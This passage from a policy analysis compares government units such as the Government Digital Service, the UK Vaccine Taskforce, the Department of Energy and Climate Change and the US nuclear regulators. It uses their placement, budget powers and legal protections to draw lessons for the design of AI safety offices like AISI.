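From the start, GDS could stop a department from spending money, which ONDCP could not do. Its patron was Francis Maude, the minister for the Cabinet Office from 2010 to 2015. In May 2010 the Cabinet Office froze new technology spending above £1 million. It made the controls permanent in March 2011, the same month it set up GDS.

Departments had to send their plans to GDS for approval at key stages of a project. The National Audit Office's *Digital transformation in government* (2017) lists the thresholds. Any new website, mobile app or online transaction for the public needed approval, whatever it cost. Other digital projects needed approval above £100,000, and general technology spending, such as an office computer system, needed it above £5 million. The minister for the Cabinet Office gave final approval for technology spending over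 £5 million. Departments sent about 500 requests a year, and by 2017 a team of eight reviewed them.

GDS reported that the controls saved £1.3 billion in the five years to April 2016, with yearly savings of between £91 million and £391 million. A written answer to Parliament, reproduced on Parallel Parliament, gives £365 million for 2012/13, which is £75 million more than the National Audit Office's figure. According to the answer, the higher figure includes savings from other work.

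Government auditors checked a sample of the savings claims every year. For 2015/16 they gave only "moderate assurance", because GDS had counted savings predicted in business cases, and departments would confirm the real reductions only when each project ended. In 2013 the National Audit Office judged that 41% of the savings from the controls were likely to last. It also criticised how GDS calculated its 2013/14 savings, according to Computer Weekly's *NAO criticises GDS IT savings method*.

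These figures are still better evidence of influence than most AI offices can offer, because GDS could compare the amount it approved with the amount a department had requested. Some projects might have shrunk anyway during years of spending cuts, so the true effect was probably smaller than £1.3 billion, though very unlikely to be zero.

The controls helped GDS change how departments presented their services online, which departments had always decided for themselves. GDS launched a single government website, GOV.UK, in October 2012 and finished moving departments to it by the end of 2014. Several departments told the National Audit Office that GDS's disruptive early role had done some good.

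GDS had much less success with Verify, a system that let people prove their identity online. Departments ran the services that needed to use it, and many had reasons to keep their own methods. In 2014 GDS expected more than 100 services to use Verify by 2016. Only 12 did by February 2017, and nine of those also let people log in another way. GDS had to soften its approach to making Verify compulsory. It needed much more help from departments with Verify than with a website, because a website mostly changed how a department published information, while Verify affected how it dealt with individual taxpayers or claimants.

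### How the controls weakened

Maude left his post in May 2015 and Mike Bracken, the head of GDS, left that September. Bracken's successor lasted less than a year. GDS's budget still rose from £96 million in 2015/16 to £150 million in 2016/17, and its staff grew to more than 650. It had far more resources than in 2011 but was less able to get its way.

From April 2017 GDS relaxed the controls. It planned to review 18 months of each department's upcoming technology projects at once, and to rely more on departments checking each other's work. *How GDS is saving money and thousands of hours* (Government Digital Service, 2018) quotes a director at the Department for Work and Pensions who said the new process had saved her colleagues thousands of hours, though a department would welcome a lighter check on its own spending.

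There was a good case for the change, though. Requests below £1 million took up 47% of the reviewers' time but produced only 1% of the savings in 2015/16. Those of £50 million or more took 4% of the time and produced 67% of the savings. GDS could have dropped most of the small reviews without losing much of the savings. A more serious problem was that many reviews came late. In 2016/17, 40% of the projects that reached the full business case stage had not been to GDS before, and by then a department had usually committed to a plan.

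In 2021 a new Cabinet Office unit, the Central Digital and Data Office, took over the spending controls, so GDS lost its strongest power while still at the centre of government. Keir Starmer's government moved both bodies to the science department in 2024 and later merged them. Dunlop says the move made it harder to recruit senior staff. In July 2026 Burnham sent GDS to the culture department.

Dunlop's claim that GDS struggled to carry out reform from the Cabinet Office is fair for Verify and for the large systems behind public services, but it fits the early years less well. Between 2011 and 2015, GDS had a determined minister and the power to refuse funding as well as its place in the Cabinet Office, and departments listened. It stayed in the Cabinet Office for nine more years, so the loss of its minister and the looser spending controls better explain its decline.

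### Where the Vaccine Taskforce sat

The Vaccine Taskforce, which the Burnham government took as a model for its AI Taskforce, belonged to a line department rather than the centre of government. It was part of the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy from its creation in April 2020, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020).

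The chair of the UK's Vaccine Taskforce, the venture capitalist Kate Bingham, reported directly to Boris Johnson, then prime minister, and was not accountable to the business or health department. She set the strategy, while a separate official was responsible for the taskforce's performance and reported to the business department's accounting officer, the civil servant who answers to Parliament for the department's spending. The department did not agree on that official's exact duties until November 2020, when it had already signed contracts for four vaccines. The arrangement seems to have worked without a clear division of labour, perhaps because everyone involved wanted the same thing.

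Bingham could not approve a vaccine contract alone. The business department, the Treasury and the Cabinet Office instead changed their own procedures to speed up decisions.

| Example of an investment | Usual route in the business department | Route for the taskforce |
|---|---|---|
| £30m | Investment committee, then ministers | A senior official |
| £100m | Investment committee, Treasury, then ministers | A panel of senior officials, then ministers |
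| £500m | Investment committee, Treasury, then ministers | Investment committee, then a panel of four ministers |

The investment committee usually took about four weeks to deal with a proposal, but it dealt with the taskforce's in seven to nine days. The ministerial panel, made up of the business and health secretaries, the chief secretary to the Treasury and a Cabinet Office minister, met six times by 8 December 2020 and approved every vaccine contract. The Treasury also had to approve anything novel or contentious, whatever its size. It therefore kept control over the money, but its minister now met with the other ministers to consider the contracts.

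The main decision the taskforce shaped was to buy several vaccines before anyone knew which would work. Officials identified about 190 candidates in April 2020 and narrowed them to 23. In June they put the chance of getting a successful vaccine to the public on schedule at between 26% and 77%. By 8 December, the day of the first vaccination, the department had signed contracts for 267 million doses at an expected cost of £2.9 billion. It paid £914 million of this before a regulator had approved any of the vaccines, and only one of the five contracts promised a full refund if the vaccine failed.

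It is hard to say how much of this was due to Bingham's access to Johnson. The government had set up the taskforce because it feared that the civil service lacked the knowledge to secure vaccines quickly. About 80 of the taskforce's roughly 200 staff came from outside the civil service, and it could draw on billions of pounds. The outside staff or the money might have led to the same contracts even if the chair had reported to the business secretary.

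The taskforce also didn't get everything it wanted, despite its access to Johnson. The business department asked for £300 million to make antibody treatments, but the Treasury left it out of the approved plan. A separate £93 million went towards opening a vaccine manufacturing centre in summer 2021, a year early, but by August 2020 officials expected it to open only two or three months early.

The taskforce also lacked the licence needed to buy vaccines, and Public Health England, which held one, had to help it get its own. Public Health England's staff knew how to run vaccination programmes, but neither they nor the health service had a regular senior seat on the taskforce's main board until September 2020, and Public Health England complained about this. The health service's advice would have been useful earlier, because the types of vaccine the taskforce bought determined how cold the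 health service had to keep them and how quickly it had to use each pack.

Bingham's term ended in December 2020. The taskforce continued until September 2022, according to the UK government's *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce*, and Johnson left office that same month. By then the taskforce had finished most of its work, so the timing is weak evidence of whether it depended on him.

### What an AI unit can borrow

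| | ONDCP | Government Digital Service | Vaccine Taskforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placement | Executive Office of the President | Cabinet Office until 2024, then two line departments | Business department |
| Authority over money | Could declare a budget inadequate; OMB and the president decided | Could block technology spending above set limits | Could propose purchases from a budget of several billion pounds; ministers approved the large ones |
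| Duration | Since 1988 | Since 2011, with strict controls for about six years | April 2020 to September 2022 |
| Clarity of goal | Low: the 1998 strategy had 5 goals, 32 objectives and 94 targets | High for the website, lower for reforming whole services | High: enough vaccine, as early as possible |

The Vaccine Taskforce had the clearest goal and the most money, and it was the only one of the three that began in a line department. The government's chosen example therefore supports giving the AI Taskforce's chair a direct line to the prime minister, as Vallance has, but not moving the unit to the centre. The July 2026 announcement also credited Vallance with leading the Vaccine Taskforce. As chief scientific adviser, he established it and chaired its expert advisory board, but Bingham chaired the taskforce itself.

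Reporting directly to the prime minister isn't enough either. NHS Test and Trace, England's contact-tracing service, began in May 2020 under Dido Harding, who also reported to Johnson. It had a far larger budget than the Vaccine Taskforce, and a parliamentary committee later found no clear evidence that its effect on infections justified the cost. Contact tracing required cooperation from councils and millions of people, while the Vaccine Taskforce mostly had to sign good contracts with a few companies. AISI likewise deals with only a few developers.

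The AI units have some of the features that helped these earlier ones. Burnham takes an interest in AI, AISI employs specialists whom an ordinary department would struggle to recruit, and the American Super Intelligence Force has members with departments of their own. But neither AISI nor the AI Taskforce has a goal as easy to check as a number of doses. It could take several years to find out whether the AI Taskforce had improved public services.

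AI offices also lack authority over other departments' budgets. A government could change this without giving them any power over companies. Under a certification rule like ONDCP's, departments would have to show an AI office what they planned to spend on AI safety and justify the amount. A control like GDS's could require the business department to get the AI office's agreement before deciding who could use public supercomputers. Finance ministries would still set the totals, but the AI office would at least see the plans before ministers settled them.

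Neither rule would help with model releases, because private developers decide whether to release their models. ONDCP and GDS dealt mainly with departments that answered to the same head of government as they did. When McCaffrey and Cohen disagreed, the president could settle it. If a developer refuses to let AISI test a model, Burnham can telephone its chief executive, but he cannot order the company to allow the test unless the law lets him.

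The Vaccine Taskforce dealt with private companies as a customer. The companies wanted its money and its promise to cover some of their legal risks, and they could not supply a vaccine to the British public until the medicines regulator had approved it. AISI has no comparable budget for buying models, and developers can launch in Britain without its approval. It can offer them skilled testing, which OpenAI has said it values, but they can also pay a private firm to attack their safeguards as a test.

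A government could try to copy the taskforce's position by refusing to buy AI from developers that do not submit their models for testing. This would give an AI unit bargaining power. Companies that sell heavily to the public sector might agree to this, but others might not. Anthropic ended up on an American national security blacklist after it refused some military uses of its models. A company willing to accept that would probably also give up a British contract if it strongly objected to the conditions.

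## Dedicated ministries and independent regulators in other policy fields

A government that wants to strengthen a policy can give it its own department and a full cabinet minister, as Britain did for climate change in 2008, instead of moving it to the centre of government. It can also separate the officials who license a technology from those who promote it, as the United States did for nuclear reactors in 1974.

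### The dispute over the fourth carbon budget

Gordon Brown created the Department of Energy and Climate Change (DECC) in October 2008, taking energy from the business department and climate policy from the environment department. DECC's secretary of state was a full cabinet member with staff, money and legal powers. Narayan's seat at cabinet doesn't give him any of those three. The Liberal Democrats asked for the department when they formed a coalition with the Conservatives in 2010 (Carter 2016, *Liberal Democrats in coalition*), and Chris Huhne took charge of it.

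Huhne also had a new law to work with, the Climate Change Act 2008, which committed Britain to cutting greenhouse gas emissions to at least 80% below their 1990 level by 2050. The Act requires governments to set carbon budgets, each of which limits the country's total emissions over five years. It also created the Committee on Climate Change, a body of independent experts that recommends the level of each budget. Ministers can choose a different level but must publish their reasons.

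Ministers had to put the fourth carbon budget, for 2023 to 2027, into law by 30 June 2011. The Committee recommended a limit of 1,950 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, half the 1990 level. It also advised meeting the limit without buying credits for reductions abroad, according to the UK Government's *Implementing the Climate Change Act 2008* (2011).

Huhne wanted to accept the Committee's figure. The business secretary, Vince Cable, wrote to the chancellor, George Osborne, and the deputy prime minister, Nick Clegg, that he was "unable to give clearance to the proposal as it stands". BBC News' *Labour turn up heat on Huhne over carbon emissions row* quotes the leaked letter, in which Cable argued that too strict a limit would burden the economy and make Britain less attractive to business. My Transcript Box's (2011) unofficial transcript of a BBC radio report adds that the Treasury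 and the transport department also opposed the figure, while the environment department and the foreign secretary, William Hague, supported it.

Huhne and Cable were both Liberal Democrats and full cabinet members, so neither party nor rank explains their disagreement. Each argued for the interests his department looked after. If energy policy had still belonged to the business department, as it did before 2008, Cable could have settled the matter before the rest of the cabinet heard about it. Because energy had its own department, a minister of equal rank could take the opposite case to the prime minister, David Cameron.

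Cameron intervened in May and backed Huhne. *Cameron deserves praise for overruling Osborne on climate change targets* (2011), a post on the left-wing blog Left Foot Forward, says that the Committee's chairman, Lord Turner, had reportedly mediated. Huhne announced the decision in the Commons on 17 May (Hansard, 2011).

Osborne secured a review of Britain's carbon budget, to be held in early 2014. If the EU's emissions trading system, which caps emissions from power stations and heavy industry, was then on a looser path than the budget, ministers would loosen the budget to match. The cabinet agreed to the budget only after adding this condition, according to BusinessGreen's *Cabinet deal over carbon budgets includes "get-out clause"*. In *The battle over the 4th carbon budget*, Forsyth thought Huhne's supporters might have declared victory too early.

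| Body | What it wanted | What it got |
|---|---|---|
| Committee on Climate Change | 1,950 million tonnes, through cuts at home | The figure, but ministers kept the option of buying credits |
| DECC | The Committee's figure | The figure, with a review |
| Business department | A weaker limit that protected industry | A promise of help for industries that use a lot of energy |
| Treasury | A weaker limit | The 2014 review |

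Huhne told MPs that the cabinet had approved the budget unanimously. British ministers have to defend cabinet decisions in public, so his statement is weak evidence of what Osborne thought.

The Act had strengthened Huhne's position before Cameron took a side. Because it set a deadline, opponents could not win by keeping the question from reaching the prime minister. They would also have had to explain publicly why they had rejected the experts' figure. But Cameron had also promised to lead the "greenest government ever", and he needed the Liberal Democrats' support to stay in office. Under a prime minister with a majority and less interest in the climate, DECC might have lost even with the same cabinet seat and the same law.

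Carbon Brief reported that Osborne hoped to weaken the budget at the review, which would have left more room for gas power. But the Act let ministers change a budget only if circumstances had changed significantly since it was set. Lord Deben, the Committee's next chairman, reminded DECC in *CCC review of the 4th Carbon Budget* that the review had to be based on the Committee's assessment of whether circumstances had changed significantly.

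In December 2013 the Committee advised that the budget "should not and cannot be changed" (UK Parliament, *No justification for review of carbon budgets*). In July 2014 Huhne's successor, Ed Davey, announced in *Review of the Fourth Carbon Budget* that the budget would stay at 1,950 million tonnes. Osborne was the more powerful minister, but the government would have risked losing in court if it had loosened the budget against the Committee's advice.

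### The Treasury's cap on energy levies

The Treasury had more control over DECC's schemes to fund clean energy. British governments support much renewable power through levies. The law requires energy suppliers to pay renewable generators more than the market price, and the suppliers pass the cost on to customers.

The money doesn't normally pass through the government. But the independent Office for National Statistics classified the largest scheme as both a tax and public spending, because the payments were compulsory. This classification gave the Treasury grounds to limit schemes it didn't fund. DECC (2011) explained the classification in a Q&A on the Levy Control Framework, which it had agreed with the Treasury that year.

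The first limits rose from about £2.1 billion in 2011/12 to £3.9 billion in 2014/15. According to the National Audit Office's *Controlling the consumer-funded costs of energy policies* (2016), if DECC forecast that costs would exceed the limit, it had to plan to bring them down. If the forecast was more than 20% over, the Treasury could impose a penalty on DECC equal to the whole excess above the limit.

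Davey wanted a much higher cap for the years to 2020, but Osborne opposed a larger subsidy. The dispute went to the "Quad" of Cameron, Osborne, Clegg and Danny Alexander, the chief secretary to the Treasury. Cameron took the Liberal Democrats' side on several points, according to The Independent's *Energy deal*, and the four agreed on £7.6 billion a year by 2020. Davey was a full member of the cabinet but not of the Quad, which decided how much his department's schemes could cost.

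The cap also treated a fall in the market price of electricity as an increase in costs. Under its newer contracts, DECC guaranteed generators a fixed price for their electricity, and customers paid a levy to cover the difference between that and the market price. If the guaranteed price is £100 and the market price falls from £50 to £40, the levy rises from £50 to £60. This uses up more of the cap, even though customers still pay £100 for that electricity and less for electricity from other sources. The National Audit Office warned that this could lead officials to cut support for renewables whenever market prices fell.

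By June 2015 the forecast for 2020/21 was £9.1 billion, 19.7% above the cap and about £20 million short of the level at which DECC could face a penalty. Falling fuel prices accounted for £0.3 billion of a £2 billion rise. DECC had also used outdated assumptions, for example about how much electricity new offshore wind farms would generate. The joint Treasury and DECC board for supervising the cap did not meet between November 2013 and July 2015. The government then changed the schemes, which reduced the forecast to £8.7 billion.

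DECC also lost disputes over its Green Deal, a loan scheme for insulating homes. Replying to Carter, Huhne said that the Treasury had repeatedly blocked a tax break for participants. The Treasury also insisted on market finance, and borrowers faced interest rates of 7–10%. By 2015 only 14,000 households had taken out a loan. The scheme was also complicated, so cheaper loans might not have made it succeed.

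An AI safety office might have a similar problem even if the companies it tested paid for its work. If a government made developers pay a levy for testing and statisticians classed the levy as a tax, the finance ministry could limit how much the office spent.

### What survived DECC's abolition

Theresa May closed the Department of Energy and Climate Change on 14 July 2016, the day after she became prime minister, and gave its work to the new Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy. She did not need an Act of Parliament to do it. Within days, Parliament approved the fifth carbon budget, because the Climate Change Act required one whichever department was in charge.

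| Policy or body | Basis | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| DECC | A prime minister's decision | May abolished it in 2016 |
| Carbon budgets and the Committee | Act of Parliament | Both survived DECC |
| 27 renewable energy contracts from 2015 | Private contracts | Survived the change of government |
| £1 billion for carbon capture | A spending promise | The government withdrew it in November 2015 |
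| Levy Control Framework | Agreement between the Treasury and DECC | The Treasury replaced it in 2017 |

Davey, also replying to Carter, wrote that Osborne had apparently wanted to cancel the contracts but learned that he couldn't because they were private agreements. Davey had signed the contracts and wanted credit for them, but the general point is sound, since a government that breaks a contract normally has to pay damages.

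The Act also let outsiders challenge ministers after DECC was abolished. Campaign groups sued, and in 2022 and 2024 the High Court ruled that government plans for meeting carbon budgets were unlawful. But a parliamentary majority could repeal the Act, and the Conservatives promised in October 2025 to do so if they returned to power.

AISI has no comparable protection. Parliament could give it a role like the Committee's. AISI would publish advice on a fixed timetable about how much public money and computing power AI safety research needs, and ministers would have to explain publicly if they rejected the advice. This could give AISI influence over decisions that ministers make themselves.

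### The Atomic Energy Commission's two jobs

Congress created the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946, when nuclear technology was mostly military. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the field to private companies and gave the AEC two conflicting jobs. The same five commissioners had to encourage companies to build reactors while also licensing those reactors and protecting the public from them.

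The conflict was clearest in research on emergency cooling. If a large pipe breaks in an ordinary reactor, the cooling water escapes, and the fuel can melt even after the reactor has shut down. Emergency systems pump in more water to prevent this. In the 1960s companies began ordering much larger reactors. The AEC's experts were no longer sure that the buildings around these reactors would contain a molten core, so public safety depended more on the emergency systems. In small tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, most of the emergency water flowed out through the broken pipe without reaching the simulated core.

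The AEC's licensing staff wanted more of this research, but officials who doubted a cooling system had to ask the division that developed and promoted reactors to fund it. The division's director, Milton Shaw, thought existing reactors were safe enough and gave priority to the breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it uses.

In January 1972 the AEC opened public hearings on its cooling rules. The hearings took up more than 100 days over the next year and a half, and experts from the AEC's own laboratories testified that they doubted the rules. The AEC then tightened them, lowering the maximum temperature allowed in the metal tubes around the fuel from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit (about 1,200 degrees Celsius). In 1973 its chair, Dixy Lee Ray, also took safety research away from Shaw's division, which resolved part of the conflict before Congress acted, and Shaw resigned.

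The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and got its own research office. Reactor development and weapons went to another agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. Critics of nuclear power supported the split because they wanted a stricter regulator, while President Richard Nixon, facing an oil crisis, wanted one that would license plants faster.

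The AEC's split comes unusually close to a test of placement alone. When the NRC opened in January 1975, it had much of the AEC's licensing staff and the same power to license reactors. The main changes were that its leaders no longer had to promote nuclear power and that it controlled its own safety research. But electricity companies were cancelling orders for reactors at the time, mostly because of costs and weaker demand, so comparing licence numbers before and after the split is a poor way to measure its effect.

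### The NRC's licensing power and its critics

Nobody may build or run a commercial reactor in the United States without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). An applicant can seek a construction permit and later an operating licence, or apply for both together. NRC staff examine the design and the site, a committee of outside experts reviews the application, and people the plant might affect can request a hearing. NRC inspectors work full time at running plants. The NRC can fine the owner or shut the plant down, as it did at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room.

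Since the NRC's early years, critics have accused it of being too close to the industry. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny found that the NRC still had some of the AEC's promotional attitude. It recommended replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator whom the president could dismiss. President Jimmy Carter kept the five commissioners but gave their chairman more authority.

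The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio is a later example. In 2001 NRC staff suspected that parts of the reactor's lid had cracked and drafted an order to close the plant by the end of the year. The NRC let the owner run it until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football through the lid's steel, down to a thin inner lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the cost to the owner had influenced the decision to wait.

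Companies that want to build reactors complain that the NRC is too slow. The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied in 2008 for a licence for two new reactors and received it in 2012. NuScale, which designs small reactors, applied for approval of its first design at the end of 2016, and the NRC completed the certification in early 2023. Applicants also pay for much of the NRC's work by the hour. But licensing was only part of the delay at Vogtle, where construction problems kept the new reactors from opening until 2023 and 2024.

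Both criticisms could be right. An official who approves a dangerous new design may be blamed for an accident, but few people will blame an official for taking another year to decide. Closing an existing plant costs its owner money every day, and the owner will complain immediately. A regulator under these pressures might be too strict with new designs and too lenient with existing plants.

### Presidential control since 2025

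In February 2025 Trump ordered independent agencies to send major rules to the Office of Management and Budget for review. Such orders had not usually applied to these agencies, according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026).

In May 2025, President Trump signed four orders on nuclear power. Executive Order 14300 required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to set a deadline of at most 18 months for deciding whether to license a new reactor, and to rewrite its regulations by November 2026. Another order had the Department of Energy approve test reactors outside its own laboratories, with the goal of starting three by 4 July 2026. These reactors do not need an NRC licence, so the department now both promotes nuclear power and approves some reactors, as the Atomic Energy Commission once did.

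In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), without giving a cause. By statute, a president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

The Supreme Court removed most of this kind of protection a year later. On 29 June 2026, it ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Trump had lawfully dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission. The majority overruled almost everything in a 1935 precedent that had protected the heads of independent agencies. Chief Justice John Roberts left room for protecting officials of an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power", according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026). Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the Constitution's text and long political practice let Congress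 limit such dismissals, according to Common Dreams' *Supreme Court Gives Trump 'King-Like' Power to Purge Independent Agencies* (2026).

The Supreme Court case concerned only the Federal Trade Commission, but the National Law Review interprets the ruling as covering the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) too. That is probably right, because issuing licences and fining plant owners look like executive work. *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026) reports critics' fears that Trump could use the ruling against the NRC. However, the Court upheld the Federal Reserve's independence the same day in *Trump v. Cook*, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026).

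A president can now fire a commissioner who refuses to send a rule to the White House for review. The Court did not decide whether lower officials keep their protection from removal, but the National Law Review points out that this may matter little, since a president can tell an agency's head to remove them. The licence requirement is still in statute, and a president cannot cancel it by order.

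The ruling makes it harder to design an independent AI regulator in the United States. Congress could create a commission to license models, but the president could probably dismiss its members at will. A purely advisory office might qualify for the exception Roberts left, though no court has decided this. If such an office did qualify, Congress could protect the leaders of an AI office from dismissal only by denying the office power over model releases. Fixed terms, one of the devices in insulation theory, now offer much less protection.

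### Where the comparison with AI models fails

The AEC's trouble over research money could easily recur in AI, because the safety staff of the EU's AI Office and Britain's AISI both work alongside people whose job is to promote AI. Giving these staff a separate budget for testing might do more good than moving them again. An organisation can sometimes arrange this internally, as the AEC did when Ray took safety research away from Shaw.

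The comparison fails on licensing, because most models don't need a licence. An applicant has to wait for the NRC's experts to finish their review, but a developer can launch a model before AISI's testers are done.

A reactor also takes years to build and stays on one site, where inspectors can visit it every day. Its owner can't move it abroad to avoid them. But an AI developer can run the same model from data centres in several countries. If the developer publishes the model's weights, anyone can copy them, and no regulator can recall the copies.

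Reviews on the NRC's timetable would be far too slow for AI. OpenAI released GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra within about five months in 2026, so even under the 18-month limit, a regulator could be reviewing a model after its developer had replaced it twice. The NRC can also ask an applicant to show that its fuel tubes will stay below a set temperature, but AI testers have no agreed limit for how much a model can help with a cyberattack.

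Data centres resemble nuclear reactors more closely than AI models do. A large data centre has a fixed site, and a government could grant it planning permission and a grid connection only if the operator agreed to report large training runs and admit inspectors. Officials would then learn about a powerful model before the developer finished it, but only if the developer trained it in their country.

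## Statistical and survey studies of government structure

The drug czar, the climate department and the nuclear regulator each had an unusual patron, law or crisis behind them, so their histories can be misleading. Political scientists have also published studies comparing hundreds of government bodies, in which any one unusual case matters less. None of these studies covers AI, and no dataset of AI safety offices and their results seems to exist.

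### How long agencies last

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, found that 251 of the 426 American government agencies he studied, all created between 1946 and 1997, had ended by the close of 1997. He gives the share as 62%, but it works out at 59%, the figure in his later work. Scholars had previously assumed that government agencies almost never end.

Lewis counted an agency as ended if the government abolished it outright or changed its name, location and functions together. He did not count agencies that only changed their names or moved intact into a larger body. By this definition, AISI and CAISI have both survived, despite AISI's move and CAISI's name changes.

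An agency's risk of ending in a given year was about 67% higher when the president belonged to a different party from the president who was in office when it was created. The risk was also about twice as high when one party held both the White House and Congress. Agencies that Congress created by statute faced about half the risk of those the executive created. If these figures apply to CAISI, a statute would help it most in a year like 2029, when a new president might take office with their party in control of Congress.

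Two years later Lewis used data on 423 agencies to test the devices that protect agencies from presidents. He modelled the logarithm of each agency's lifetime, and the coefficient for creation by statute was 0.49. Agencies created by statute therefore lasted about 60% longer (e^0.49 ≈ 1.6), with the other variables in the model held equal.

Agencies that could bypass the White House's normal budget review had close to a 60% chance of surviving 50 years, compared with 20% for other agencies. The difference was smaller for agencies whose leaders had fixed terms, at about 35% compared with 25% for the rest, but this estimate was imprecise and the difference could plausibly be due to chance.

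Congress may protect the agencies it cares about most, and its support might keep them from being abolished even without the legal protection. Lewis tried to rule this out by controlling for political conditions when each agency began, such as whether different parties held the presidency and Congress, and his results barely changed. But he had no direct measure of how hard an agency's supporters would fight for it, and he did not record how close each agency was to the president. His work is therefore good evidence about legal protection but provides little evidence about moving an office towards the centre.

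Research on British executive agencies, which provide particular government services, also finds that politics affected closures more than performance did between 1989 and 2012. Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially ones that attracted a lot of media attention. Missing performance targets did not raise an agency's risk of closure, and the agencies that replaced closed ones performed no better. Agencies that depended less on the government's budget were somewhat safer. AISI depends on that budget, so good technical work may not protect it from a new prime minister.

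Protecting an agency may also give the next government a reason to reorganise it. *Agency Problems and the Politics of Administrative Reorganization* follows every agency in the Swedish executive from 1960 to 2014 and argues that governments often restructure agencies to undo protections their predecessors put in place.

### Whose signals officials follow

Norway has unusually good evidence on how placement affects an office's own staff. *Political Leadership and Bureaucratic Autonomy* (Egeberg and Trondal, 2009) used surveys of Norwegian officials in ministries and agencies. Agencies are permanent bodies that are formally separate from a ministry, though a minister still answers for them. The surveys went to all ministry officials above a certain grade and to every third agency official at the same grade. Response rates ranged from 59% to 72%, and the 2006 surveys alone had 3,326 respondents.

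| Share of officials who called each one important | Signals from political leaders | Professional considerations | Wishes of the people their office serves or affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministries, 1986 | 90% | 90% | 67% |
| Agencies, 1986 | 53% | 92% | 80% |
| Ministries, 1996 | 89% | 91% | 58% |
| Agencies, 1996 | 58% | 93% | 71% |
| Ministries, 2006 | 89% | 95% | 67% |
| Agencies, 2006 | 67% | 94% | 77% |

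Ministry officials paid more attention to politicians than agency officials did, even among those who spent much of their time on laws and regulations. In 2006, 96% of such officials in ministries called political signals important, against 76% in agencies. The gap also remained among senior officials, at 94% against 73%. Ministry officials do more political work, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

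Egeberg and Trondal then analysed these four factors together, measuring their effects on a common scale. Whether an official worked in a ministry or an agency had an effect of 0.25, and the amount of public debate about the official's field had an effect of 0.28. Rank and law-making work had effects about half that size. Together, the factors explained 24% of the variation in officials' answers.

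A minister can also gain influence over an agency without moving it. In 2006, 72% of Norwegian agency officials whose parent ministry had a unit covering the same field called political signals important, compared with 47% of those whose ministry had no such unit. A commerce secretary who wanted more control over CAISI could hire a few people who understood its work. Physical distance seems to matter less. *Agencification and location*, based on another large Norwegian survey, found that an agency's autonomy and influence depended little on where in the country it was. If that carries over, CAISI's officials would gain more from a change in whom they report to than from offices in the White House.

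The surveys record what officials say they consider important, and nobody checked their answers against decisions. People who like working with politicians may be more likely to apply to ministries in the first place. The surveys also measure whether officials listen to ministers, while the access argument is mostly about whether ministers listen to officials.

Almost everyone in both kinds of body valued professional considerations, which offers some reassurance to people who worry that testers near a head of government will stop acting as experts. But an official can value expertise and still delay an awkward report when a minister asks. The Norwegian comparison also fits AISI's move poorly, because the institute was inside a department before July 2026 and still is.

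### Did closeness to power help women's policy agencies?

Women's policy agencies are government bodies that promote women's rights and equality between the sexes. By the mid-1980s the United Nations had identified 127 member states that had one. They range from full ministries to advisory commissions, and many have to persuade other departments that hold the money and the legal powers. An AI minister trying to influence the energy department is in much the same position.

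The Research Network on Gender Politics and the State, founded in 1995, studied whether these agencies helped women's movements get what they wanted. *The Impact of Women's Participation and Leadership on Policy Outcomes* (2005), by Amy Mazur, one of the network's coordinators, reported preliminary results from 132 policy debates in Western democracies since 1970. The debates covered abortion, job training, prostitution, women's political representation and a "hot issue" of national importance in each country, such as the 35-hour work week in France.

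The researchers judged each outcome by whether the government changed policy in the way the movement wanted and whether it let people from the movement take part. Full success required both. They classified an agency as an "insider" if it took up the movement's aims and got them into the main terms of the debate, "marginal" if it took up the aims without changing the debate, and "symbolic" if it did neither.

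Mazur's overall percentages add up to 105, so her figures for the separate issues are safer to use. They imply that agencies were insiders in about 53 debates, and that the movement had full success in 44 of them. It had full success in only 13 of the remaining 78 or so.

Part of this gap comes from the definitions. An agency counted as an insider only if it had changed the terms of the debate, and a government that accepts an agency's terms is probably already willing to change the policy. Similarly, if AISI were counted as influential only when a developer had accepted its findings, a study would likely find that developers usually acted in those cases.

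The movement also got at least some of what it wanted in about 33 debates where no agency was active. Women in parliament often helped, as did men in important government posts, and sometimes the government already wanted the same thing. So some of the insiders' successes might also have happened without them.

Closeness to power explained success on some issues and not on others.

| Issue | Debates | Full success with an insider agency | Closeness to power |
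|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 33 | 33% | Successful agencies were typically closer than symbolic ones |
| Job training | 24 | 22% | Some successful agencies were close and others distant |
| Prostitution | 30 | 37% | Mazur reports no pattern |
| Political representation | 33 | 48% | No single type of government agency did best; successful women's sections in parties tended to be close to party leaders |
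| Hot issues | 12 | 8% | All three insider agencies in government were close |

Three hot-issue debates are too few to show much, and feminists led all three agencies, so feminist leadership could explain the result equally well. The abortion debates best support the access argument, but the successful agencies usually had their own staff and budget too. On prostitution, the common features of successful agencies were staff and budget. On political representation, agencies with few resources succeeded about as readily as well-funded ones.

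Policymakers' views seem to have mattered more than the agency's design. On prostitution, their views were compatible with the movement's demands in 11 of the 12 debates with an insider agency, and a left-wing government was in power in 10. On abortion, a left-wing party governed in well over half of the successes and in only one failure. On job training, five of the six complete failures happened where employers and unions largely kept outsiders out of decisions. Political representation was an exception, since compatible views were almost as common in the failures as in the successes.

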